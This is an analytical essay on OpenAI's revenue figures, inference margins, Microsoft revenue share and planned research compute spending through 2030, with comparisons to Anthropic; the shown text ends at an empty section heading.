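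In an internal memo that leaked in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed that the way Anthropic accounted for its arrangements with Amazon and Google inflated its headline figures. She also wrote that OpenAI's figures were closer to what a public company would have to report. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* quotes Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, who thought that neither company's annualized revenue would survive a proper audit.

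Dresser was right that gross booking raises Anthropic's revenue, but the effect seems fairly small. Sales through cloud partners made up half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' analysis, and the partners kept about 16% of that money. Booking those sales net would therefore have cut Anthropic's total revenue by about 8%. If the mix was still the same in July 2026, net booking would have reduced its annualized revenue from $65 billion to about $60 billion. Gross booking also has more support than Rolfes' remark might suggest. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic used it in the prospectus for its public offering, and an auditor has to approve the annual accounts in a prospectus.

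### $50 billion or $70 billion

In the autumn of 2026, this accounting difference became part of the public confusion over how much OpenAI was earning. Three figures for its annualized revenue came out within two months.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was a little over $40 billion in mid-August, about double the level at the end of 2025. On 29 September Mills reported a figure of nearly $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Technology shares fell that day, and Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, lost 5.5%.

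The $50 billion is OpenAI's own revenue by its usual net method, and the quarterly results support it. If annualized revenue grew by 77% to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $28 billion. With steady growth, it would have averaged $39 billion, which gives just under $10 billion for the quarter, the amount OpenAI reported. If annualized revenue had reached $70 billion by the same method, quarterly revenue would have been nearly $14 billion.

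It is less clear what the $70 billion measured. Mills' sources called it an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Wheatley's source also said that the figure, which Wheatley gave as $68 billion, included partners' gross revenue. But if OpenAI's partners kept 16% of each sale, as Anthropic's do, a difference of $20 billion would require $125 billion of sales through partners, two and a half times OpenAI's entire revenue.

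Gross booking can account for the gap only if partners keep most of what customers pay for OpenAI's models, or if the estimate included sales from which OpenAI earns nothing. There may be many such sales. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of that revenue around April, when the two companies changed their agreement, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Adding Azure sales to OpenAI's total would not make it comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic keeps about $84 of each $100 it books.

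Dina also relays another account, from The Information, in which the figure was a single investor's estimate. Friar had told investors that annualized revenue grew by 70% between the end of June and the end of September, and the investor worked out a total from that. The most obvious method is to multiply the $40 billion already in the press by 1.7, which gives $68 billion. If the investor did this, the result was too high for two reasons. The $40 billion was the level in mid-August, when much of the quarter's growth had already happened, and it still included Azure revenue that OpenAI no longer received. This explanation is a guess, but it gives Wheatley's figure exactly without assuming enormous sales through partners.

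Reports also conflict on who was responsible for the earlier figure. Reuters said OpenAI had indicated nearly $70 billion to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the figure to the company. The Financial Times blamed "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI. The figure went uncorrected for nine days while OpenAI was raising money, and The Information reported that OpenAI had not disputed it.

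On 9 October, a day after the lower figure came out, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year after all, mainly through sales to businesses. OpenAI's December forecast of $35 billion in revenue for the year does not fit well with this. Revenue was $22.4 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter. That is a rate of about $50 billion a year and would mean almost no growth since September. If the annualized rate rose steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion, revenue would be about $15 billion for the quarter and more than $37 billion for the year.

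OpenAI may have given investors a cautious number that it expects to beat, most of the growth may come in December, or growth may have slowed sharply after the third quarter. How fast OpenAI has to grow in 2027 depends on which explanation is right. If it starts the year at an annualized $70 billion and grows steadily, it has to double to about $140 billion by the end of the year to collect $105 billion of revenue. If it starts at $50 billion, it has to more than triple, to about $160 billion.

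## What it costs to answer users' requests

OpenAI has to run its models to earn this revenue, and it rents most of the chips they run on. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token needs another round of calculation, and the cost of an answer is the cost of the chip time those calculations use.

Inference costs rise with the number of users, the length of the answers and how long the model reasons before giving them. Suppose a group of chips costs $36 an hour and produces 10,000 tokens a second for all the users it is serving. That is 36 million tokens an hour, or $1 per million. A 500-token answer then costs a twentieth of a cent. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs about a cent, 21 times as much. An agent that reads files, tries things out and corrects its mistakes might use two million tokens and cost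 $2. The prices in this example are invented, but the proportions are realistic.

Rented chips cost the same whether or not anyone uses them. At half load, each token in this example costs twice as much, so OpenAI has good reason not to reserve more computing than it needs. In 2025 it reserved too little, and inference costs quadrupled while revenue grew to 3.5 times its 2024 level, The Decoder reported. The adjusted gross margin, the version OpenAI shows investors, fell from 40% to 33%. Missing the 46% target cost the company about $1.7 billion.

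### The cost of free users

Fortune (2025) reported a much better figure for 2025. OpenAI's "compute margin" was 70% in October, up from 52% at the end of 2024. This margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of running models for paying users only.

Free users explain the difference between the two margins. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, according to a figure from The Information cited in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). That is 34% of revenue, which gives a compute margin of 66% for the whole year. The rest of the $8.4 billion inference bill, about $4 billion, went on free users and lowered the margin by roughly 30 points.

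ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and about 900 million a year later, so the average free user cost OpenAI something like $6 in 2025. Rolfes estimates that free users cost $2.9 billion in total, which would be less than $5 each. In August 2026, advertising was bringing in $1.10 a year per weekly user, about a fifth of that cost. Raising this to $6 would cover the cost of free users' inference, and is far more plausible than reaching the $37 that OpenAI forecasts for 2030.

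At a compute margin of 70%, a $20 subscription costs OpenAI about $6 a month to serve on average, though heavy users cost much more. Rolfes also estimates that each paying user costs $78 to $89 a month, and that only the most expensive subscriptions cover their cost of delivery. The $78 to $89 estimate is far too high for a cost of delivery, because it spreads all of OpenAI's running costs, including research, over its 55 million subscribers.

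### Why the audited margin is higher

The audited accounts imply a gross margin of 43% for 2025, ten percentage points above the adjusted figure. The two measures also moved in opposite directions.

| Gross margin | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, as shown to investors | 40% | 33% |
| Calculated from the audited accounts | 28% | 43% |

The most likely reason is that OpenAI doesn't count the cost of serving free users as cost of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues argue that OpenAI counts it under sales and marketing, treating free ChatGPT as its main advertisement. They noticed that one report put OpenAI's sales and marketing costs for 2024 at $300 million, while another implied more than $1 billion. The difference would make sense if the larger figure included computing for free users. The audited figure turned out to be $1.11 billion.

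Moving free users out of cost of revenue doesn't fully explain the accounts, though. That change alone would leave a cost of revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and a margin of 66%. The accounts show $7.5 billion, so OpenAI must also include something that the adjusted margin leaves out. This is probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which came to about $2.6 billion at the reported rate of 20%. Adding it brings the total to $7.1 billion, and the remaining $0.4 billion could plausibly be customer support, payment fees and similar costs.

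The accounts' breakdown of payments to Microsoft, which Zitron published, allows a test of this explanation.

| 2025, $ billion | Total cost | Charged by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 |

Microsoft's $6.05 billion included a $2.6 billion revenue share, which leaves about $3.4 billion for computing, or three quarters of what OpenAI spent on serving paying users. If Microsoft had supplied the same proportion of the computing for free users, it would have charged about $3 billion under sales and marketing, but it charged $0.53 billion.

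So the explanation fits the totals but not the breakdown. It could still hold if OpenAI served most free users on other suppliers' chips, but there is no evidence that it divided its traffic that way. Or OpenAI may book some of the cost as research and development, perhaps because free users' conversations help it improve its models. In that case, some of the $10.59 billion that Zitron takes to be training is really inference. Or the cost of serving free users may be in cost of revenue after all, and the revenue share somewhere else, but that makes it hard to explain why the audited margin for 2024 was so much lower than the adjusted one.

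How these costs are classified doesn't change the operating loss. But the 43% is a poor guide to the cost of serving all ChatGPT users, and the adjusted 33% is a better starting point for judging OpenAI's forecasts.

### The forecast of 52% to 67%

In February 2026, OpenAI forecast gross margins of 52% to 67% for the coming years, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had previously hoped for 70% by 2029. The 52% figure is probably for 2026. Sacra, which compiles data on private companies, puts projected inference costs for that year at $14.1 billion, which would leave a margin of 53% on the $30 billion of revenue OpenAI then expected.

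OpenAI's margin in the first quarter of 2026 was 39%, according to The Decoder. Inference took 61 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 67. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* blames the quarter's cash burn on inference, which it says gets more expensive to deliver as more people use it. The total cost of inference does rise with use, but it rose more slowly than revenue, so something else must be causing the burn to grow.

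OpenAI would need a gross margin of about 55% in the remaining three quarters to average 52% over 2026 on revenue of $35 billion. No gross margin for any of those quarters seems to have become public. If the second-quarter margin was still 39%, the third-quarter margin could have been anywhere from 18% to 59%. OpenAI's costs, leaving out pay in shares, rose by about $4.1 billion from the second quarter to the third, and the margin was 18% if all of that increase was inference and 59% if none of it was. The adjusted operating margin improved in the third quarter, but that doesn't narrow the range, because spreading research and salaries over 50% more revenue could have produced the gain without any improvement in inference.

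The forecast for 2030 is very sensitive to the gross margin. On $284 billion of revenue, a margin of 52% instead of 67% would reduce gross profit by $43 billion, which is more than the $39 billion of positive cash flow that OpenAI expected that year. If the margin fell 13 points short of the forecast, as it did in 2025, gross profit would be $37 billion lower.

The margin also depends on advertising. OpenAI already pays to serve the users who see advertisements, so advertising adds revenue but very little inference. Rolfes expects advertising to earn a margin similar to or below the rest of the business, which would be right only if advertising had to cover the whole cost of the free service. If 67% is the forecast for 2030, inference and other direct costs come to about $94 billion that year. Without the $102 billion of advertising in the February forecast, the same costs would leave a margin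 of 48%. OpenAI could make up for some of this by giving free users less, but it would probably lose some of them.

Rolfes calculates that OpenAI breaks even with a gross margin of 54% at $30 billion of revenue, or 42% at $100 billion. These thresholds are much too low given OpenAI's planned spending. The first would leave $16 billion to pay for everything except inference, and the second $42 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027.

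### Cheaper answers, and more of them

The strongest reason to expect better margins is that AI of a given ability gets cheaper very quickly. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Contributors to this fall include better chips and smaller models that match the results of older, larger ones.

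Inference would soon be a minor expense for OpenAI if its customers didn't want more than last year's answers. Newer models reason for longer, and agents work through long tasks with many steps. In the example above, reasoning alone made an answer 21 times as expensive.

If the cost per token falls tenfold while use grows twentyfold, total inference costs double. The effect on the margin depends on how customers pay. A hypothetical company has three groups of users, all growing equally fast, and starts with a margin close to OpenAI's in 2025. Developers pay by the token, and competition forces the company to cut their price tenfold, in line with its costs. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee however much they use.

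| | Revenue before | Cost before | Revenue after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | $100 | $35 | $200 | $70 |
| Subscribers | $100 | $35 | $100 | $70 |
| Free users | $0 | $60 | $0 | $120 |
| **Total** | **$200** | **$130** | **$300** | **$260** |
| **Gross margin** | | **35%** | | **13%** |

This company's margin is much worse even though its unit cost fell tenfold, because use grew by more than that. The margin would have stayed at 35% if use had grown tenfold, and would have risen to 57%, within OpenAI's forecast range, if use had grown only fivefold.

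For developers, the margin depends only on the ratio of cost to price, not on growth in use. To raise the margin from 33% to 67%, the cost per dollar of sales has to halve, so unit costs have to fall by twice the factor that prices do. That is easily possible when costs fall 13-fold in a year, provided competitors don't pass on the same savings to their customers, but they seem to be doing so. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly caught in a price war with Chinese companies, and OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts.

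OpenAI has more control over the cost of serving subscribers and free users. It can limit how many requests they make, answer simple questions with a smaller model, or charge extra for agents. The example also leaves out fees from new subscribers, because it assumes that the same people use the service more. OpenAI's growth will come both from new subscribers, who improve the margin, and from heavier use by existing ones, which hurts the margin when someone starts running agents all day for the same $20.

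On this evidence, a 52% margin looks reachable, but 67% looks hard to reach. The margin improved to 39% before the summer's price cuts, and OpenAI has already missed one margin target in a year when its sales almost exactly matched its plan.

### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI also hopes to lower its costs by designing chips. In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip built only for inference. The two companies took it from design to production in nine months. OpenAI plans to install enough of the chips to use gigawatts of power, as much as a large city.

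At a chip conference in August, OpenAI presented tests in which its Jalapeño chip processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as much per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI ran the tests itself, using three models whose weights anyone can download (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*). The comparison used each chip's official power rating, and Jalapeño's advantage shrinks when all the electricity a data centre draws for each chip is counted. It also falls to about 1.5 times at best when the Nvidia system predicts several tokens at once. OpenAI did not test Jalapeño against Vera Rubin, the newer Nvidia system that it has agreed to buy.

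Efficiency per kilowatt is a poor measure of cost, because electricity is a fairly small part of what a chip costs to own. The price OpenAI pays Broadcom for each Jalapeño is not public. The chip may save money mainly because OpenAI avoids paying the very high profit Nvidia makes on its own chips. If, as a generous guess, Jalapeño does 1.5 times as much inference per dollar as the chips it replaces and handles half of OpenAI's inference, the total inference bill would fall by a sixth, and a margin of 39% would become 49%.

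That gain is worthwhile, but a year of strong price competition could erase about as much. It also comes too late for 2026, because OpenAI planned to start installing the chips only towards the end of the year. In June, Rolfes expected no savings from OpenAI's first Broadcom chip before 2027, and thought a successful launch could bring the gross margin to 45%.

The same analyst note says Anthropic's inference is three to four times cheaper than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers. This is hard to believe. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Anthropic projected a gross margin of about 40% in December 2025, only a little above OpenAI's. If its costs were three times lower, it would have had to charge far less than OpenAI for the same work to have such a similar margin.

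### Microsoft's share of revenue

OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue under an agreement that goes back to Microsoft's early investments. The reported rate is 20%, though Sevilla and colleagues note that neither company has publicly confirmed it. Cheaper chips don't reduce this cost, because it depends only on sales. The adjusted gross margin apparently excludes it, since nearly all the costs in that measure are for inference. In 2025, OpenAI had 33 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying for inference, and about 13 cents after also paying Microsoft.

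Sevilla and colleagues also leave the share out of their own margin estimate because they consider it a division of profits, not a cost of running models. That is sensible for judging whether AI models can be profitable, but an estimate of when OpenAI will break even should include the share among its costs.

The two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Rolfes reports that the rate stayed at 20% but OpenAI's total payments through 2030 are now capped at $38 billion. By the same estimate, OpenAI would have paid $108 billion to $135 billion without the cap, so it saves $70 billion to $97 billion.

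The upper estimate applies if OpenAI's February forecast comes true. The table assumes that the cap covers payments from the start of 2026 and that revenue is $120 billion in 2028 and $184 billion in 2029.

| $ billion | Revenue | 20% share, no cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 2027 | 62 | 12 | 12 |
| 2028 | 120 | 24 | 20 |
| 2029 | 184 | 37 | 0 |
| 2030 | 284 | 57 | 0 |
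| **Total** | **680** | **136** | **38** |

Nearly all of the saving comes in 2029 and 2030. The cap doesn't lower OpenAI's payments in the two years when it most needs to raise money, unless the companies also changed when the payments fall due. OpenAI would reach the cap in the first half of 2028 if its revenue matched the higher forecast it made in December. If its revenue from 2026 to 2030 came to less than $190 billion, 20% of it would be less than $38 billion, and the cap would save nothing.

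In February, two months before the renegotiation, OpenAI was already forecasting $39 billion of positive cash flow for 2030. That casts doubt on Rolfes's claim that positive cash flow depends on the cap, without which "the 2030 profitability model cannot exist." The cap adds as much as $57 billion to that year's cash flow if OpenAI's forecast assumed it would pay the full share, but much less if the forecast already assumed better terms. OpenAI's projections made after the deal show it burning more cash through 2030, so it evidently plans to increase spending by more than the deal saved.

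The terms after 2030 are not public. If OpenAI had to pay 20% again from 2031, it would owe $57 billion a year on revenue of $284 billion, enough to turn the positive cash flow forecast for 2030 back into a deficit.

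## The $121 billion for research computing

At the gross margins OpenAI forecast in February 2026, inference would take between a third and a half of its revenue. Research compute would take all or nearly all of its revenue in each year from 2026 to 2028. This is the largest cost in the forecast and the one OpenAI has the most freedom to change, so the break-even date depends heavily on how much the company chooses to spend on research in 2029 and 2030.

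### What research compute buys

Most of the money pays for work that customers never see. Researchers try out ideas on small models before they train a large one. They might change the mix of training text, train a model a thousandth of the full size on it, and compare the result with a model trained on the old mix. If the new mix helps, they repeat the test at ten and then a hundred times the size, because many ideas that improve a small model do nothing for a big one. Some runs fail because chips break or the training becomes unstable, and some finished models never go on sale because they are no better than the last one.

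Research compute is also used to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by an existing model. A model might produce a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program then keeps the correct ones for training the next model. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. In both cases the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do in inference, but the text is for training rather than for customers.

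A company runs many tests before the final training run, which produces the model that customers use. In a made-up example, the final run costs $400 million. Testing 300 ideas at a thousandth of that size costs $120 million, retesting the best 30 at a twentieth costs $600 million, and four rehearsals at a quarter of the size cost $400 million. The company spends $1.12 billion before the final run, which is only 26% of the total.

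OpenAI's real share was lower in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $5 billion on research compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. Less than $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time) running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 65,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $374 million.

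The 2024 total is partly an estimate. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research cost was spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, research compute would be $4 billion and final runs would be about 12% of it, so the conclusion still holds.

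No newer breakdown of OpenAI's spending seems to be public. The best later evidence comes from MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can see what has already worked, so final runs should take up a larger share of their compute. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't, because it is close to OpenAI's.

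Denain and Wu also give a formula for the price of a training run, which helps show how large $121 billion is:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip they use as a standard performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 25% of that speed and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's costs will differ because it uses several kinds of chip, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than the 25% assumed here. Still, $121 billion would pay for more than 500 runs of 10²⁶ operations.

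Unless final runs become vastly larger, the 2028 budget is mostly for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That makes it easier to cut than a budget for final runs, because a company may lose very little by cancelling the least promising tenth of its experiments, while cancelling half of a final run would leave it with no model to sell.

### The path from $32 billion to $121 billion and back

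The table compares planned spending on research computing with the rest of the February forecast. The amounts for the last two years follow from the total of nearly $440 billion and the drop that Peers reported for 2030.

| $ billion | Revenue | Research compute | Research as share of revenue | Everything else | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 32 | 107% | 23 | -25 |
| 2027 | 62 | 65 | 105% | 54 | -57 |
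| 2028 | about 120 | 121 | about 100% | 84 | -85 |
| 2029 | 184 | about 125 | 68% | 110 | -51 |
| 2030 | 284 | about 97 | 34% | 148 | 39 |

"Everything else" is the amount needed to make the other columns add up. It covers inference, Microsoft's share of revenue, salaries, marketing and equipment. Both this amount and the 2028 revenue are approximate.

The "$100 million" that Fast Company printed for 2030 must mean $100 billion. Otherwise, nearly all of the $222 billion planned for 2029 and 2030 would be spent in 2029, which the article described as only slightly more expensive than 2028.

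OpenAI forecasts that its cash flow will improve by $124 billion between 2028 and 2030. Revenue rises by $164 billion and spending on everything except research computing rises by $64 billion, which accounts for $100 billion of the improvement. A $24 billion cut in research computing accounts for the rest. The cut matters less than the end of growth in research spending. If research computing still equalled revenue in 2030, as it nearly does in the first three years, OpenAI would burn $148 billion that year.

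If revenue and other costs match the forecast, OpenAI could spend up to $136 billion on research compute in 2030 without negative cash flow. That is 12% more than in 2028, or growth of about 6% a year. OpenAI planned for research compute to grow by 103% in 2027 and 86% in 2028. It could therefore avoid negative cash flow without the 2030 cut, but only if research spending went from nearly doubling every year to hardly growing, right after the most expensive year in the company's history.

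### How many chips $121 billion would rent

Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour in the general market, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu used a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for a closely related chip in March 2026. At $2, $121 billion buys 60.5 billion chip-hours, enough to run 6.9 million H100s continuously for a year. The number would be 9.2 million at $1.50 and 4.6 million at $3.00.

An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. 6.9 million of them would draw nearly 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI converted the data-centre capacity that OpenAI has disclosed into about 1.7 million chips. If those are comparable to H100s, OpenAI would need four times as many for research alone, and more to serve its users.

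This calculation uses today's chips for a budget two years away. Newer chips do more work for each dollar and each kilowatt, so $121 billion in 2028 should buy more computing than 6.9 million H100s provide, probably with less electricity.

Computing prices are also moving in both directions. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter 2026 operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought on short commitments, which cost it "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A month later, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared beneath a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

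Cheaper computing lowers OpenAI's research bill only if the company keeps the amount of research fixed and can get the lower price under its contracts. If prices halved, OpenAI could do the same research for about $60 billion, or twice as much for $121 billion. So far, AI companies have mostly chosen to do more research when computing gets cheaper.

### Reasons to expect higher spending

OpenAI has not yet held its research spending flat while its revenue grew. Using Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion, research compute was 135% of revenue in 2024. For 2025, the $10.6 billion that Microsoft charged under research and development would be 81% of revenue. Epoch AI's figures give a lower estimate for 2025. It put OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Subtracting $8.4 billion for inference leaves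 about $8 billion for research, or 63% of revenue.

Sevilla and colleagues mention investors who worry that research costs will keep rising in step with revenue. The record is short but supports the worry, since research compute roughly doubled in 2025 and OpenAI planned to triple or quadruple it in 2026.

Competition is the obvious reason the research spending might continue. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. OpenAI's share of the consumer market fell from around 90% in 2024 to between 60% and 70% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, with Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity gaining the share it lost. A company whose best model stays ahead for only a few months has to keep doing a great deal of research to compete.

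Rijo reports that Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is twice what OpenAI plans to spend on research computing through 2030, but the two numbers are hard to compare because Anthropic's also covers inference and stretches over about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about $45 billion a year, though Anthropic will probably spend much of it early.

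Anthropic's spending suggests that OpenAI could compete for less. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 55% of its revenue. OpenAI's February plan implied about $16 billion for research compute alone over the same six months, if it spent evenly through the year. Anthropic still had higher revenue than OpenAI, and customers considered its models at least as good.

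Anthropic may be closing that gap. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. About $2 billion of the third-quarter figure was a charge for matching employees' donations, and most of the rest of the increase was probably computing. If Anthropic now spends more to stay ahead, OpenAI will find it harder to level off its spending in 2029.

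Better models have also tended to need much more computing than the ones they replaced. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much computing to train each whole-numbered GPT model as the one before. GPT-5 broke the pattern, but Epoch AI thought larger training runs could return because OpenAI's total research compute had grown so much relative to such runs.

A run 100 times the size of GPT-4.5 would cost about $37 billion at the prices in the example above, nearly a third of the 2028 research budget. If final runs still took only a tenth of research compute, as in 2024, the whole budget would have to be about $370 billion. OpenAI's forecast budget is therefore too small for another hundredfold increase unless computing gets much cheaper or experiments take a far smaller share.

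### Reasons to expect lower spending

Better methods can replace some of that computing. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' abilities in recent years, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic used to train its models. Some Anthropic models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the state of the art. If that is typical, a company can stay close to the state of the art without making its final training runs 100 times larger each generation.

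It is a weaker argument for spending less on research as a whole. People find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which already use most research compute. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A method that halves the cost of reaching a given ability also lets a company learn more from its next experiment for the same money, and a company with strong rivals will usually want to run that experiment.

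AI systems that do research themselves could raise or lower spending. According to Rijo, Anthropic stated in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI picks experiments better than people do, a laboratory wastes less on ideas that fail. If nine tenths of research compute goes on work other than final runs, and AI makes a third of that work unnecessary, the research bill would fall by 30%, or about $36 billion in 2028.

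But an AI researcher can think of more experiments than a human one, and each experiment needs chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for how AI might develop, assumes that the leading company will give its AI researchers large computing budgets, with 35% of the company's computing going to research experiments, 20% to synthetic data, and only 5% to 10% to running the AI researchers themselves. The forecast has no data behind its later years, but its reasoning is sound. Once ideas are plentiful, the supply of chips to test them limits research, so the company has more reason to buy chips.

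Anthropic seems to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more computing than the roughly $800 billion it had committed to by then. So using AI to improve AI is more likely to raise OpenAI's spending over the next few years than to lower it. It might save money later if the systems become good enough to settle most questions without large experiments.

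An agreement between the laboratories could remove some of the pressure. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies accept evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could pass a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If every leading company had to wait at the same point, none would lose customers by training less.

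How much money this saved would depend on how the companies measured ability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's work on difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would then move its spending from one kind of research to another, and the total might not fall. Safety tests and safeguards also need computing.

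The proposal is also only a few days old, and no agreement exists. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in October, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did the same. Chinese developers would presumably have to join too. It would be a mistake to count on such limits when forecasting OpenAI's costs for 2029.

Outside funding is a more dependable limit on research spending, because OpenAI has to persuade investors or lenders to pay for whatever its customers don't. If its research budget grew with revenue, it would need over $140 billion from them in 2030 alone. If they won't provide that much, they can force research spending to level off, whether or not OpenAI thinks that wise. Cash flow would then improve, but OpenAI's models might be weaker and its revenue lower than the forecast assumes.

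Research spending will quite likely grow more slowly after 2028, because it can't keep doubling. A fall in 2030 is much less likely. The published projections don't explain why OpenAI would need less research compute in 2030 than in 2029, and most of the pressures on the company would lead it to need more.

### Changes since April

No revised figure for research compute in 2028 has become public since the Journal reported $121 billion, but OpenAI has raised its planned spending on computing as a whole. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company increased its expected spending through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion to give its models an edge in the competition for computing power. The July presentation gave a figure of $856 billion, though Stan points out that this includes infrastructure and may not measure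 the same thing.

If research compute rose in proportion to the increase that Hess reports, the 2028 figure would now be about $151 billion. But OpenAI also raised its revenue forecasts, and serving more customers takes more inference, so some or all of the extra $150 billion could be for inference.

OpenAI's December forecast for 2027 is a better guide to its research compute spending. It expects $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of cash burn that year, so it plans to pay out about $145 billion. In the February forecast, everything except research took 87% of revenue in 2027 and 70% in 2028. If the 2027 share falls between those two, OpenAI has $54 billion to $72 billion left for research compute. The original plan of $65 billion is near the middle of that range, so planned research spending apparently hasn't grown. It would now be 62% of revenue instead of 105% because forecast revenue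 has grown.

In July, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash through 2030. In December, it forecast burning $85 billion in the two years through 2027. If the July total still holds, it would burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, twice the $97 billion in its February forecast, even though it now expects more revenue in 2030.

The extra money may not be for research. In *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of The Information's December report, 杨 (2026) attributes this year's cash burn mainly to large computing deals and hardware development. OpenAI may be paying for data centres and chips that will mostly serve customers. Higher revenue would also let it spend more on research. If revenue reaches OpenAI's July target of $350 billion in 2030 and all other spending takes 52% of it, as in the February forecast, OpenAI could spend up to $168 billion on research compute before cash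 flow turned negative. That would allow research compute spending to grow 18% a year from $121 billion in 2028, instead of 6%.

OpenAI's record on this cost is a reason to expect it to spend more than it forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI expected to spend just over $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030, and that developing models was already costing more than it had planned. Five months later, its forecast for training alone was nearly three times the September figure.

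## Whether AI models earn back what they cost to develop

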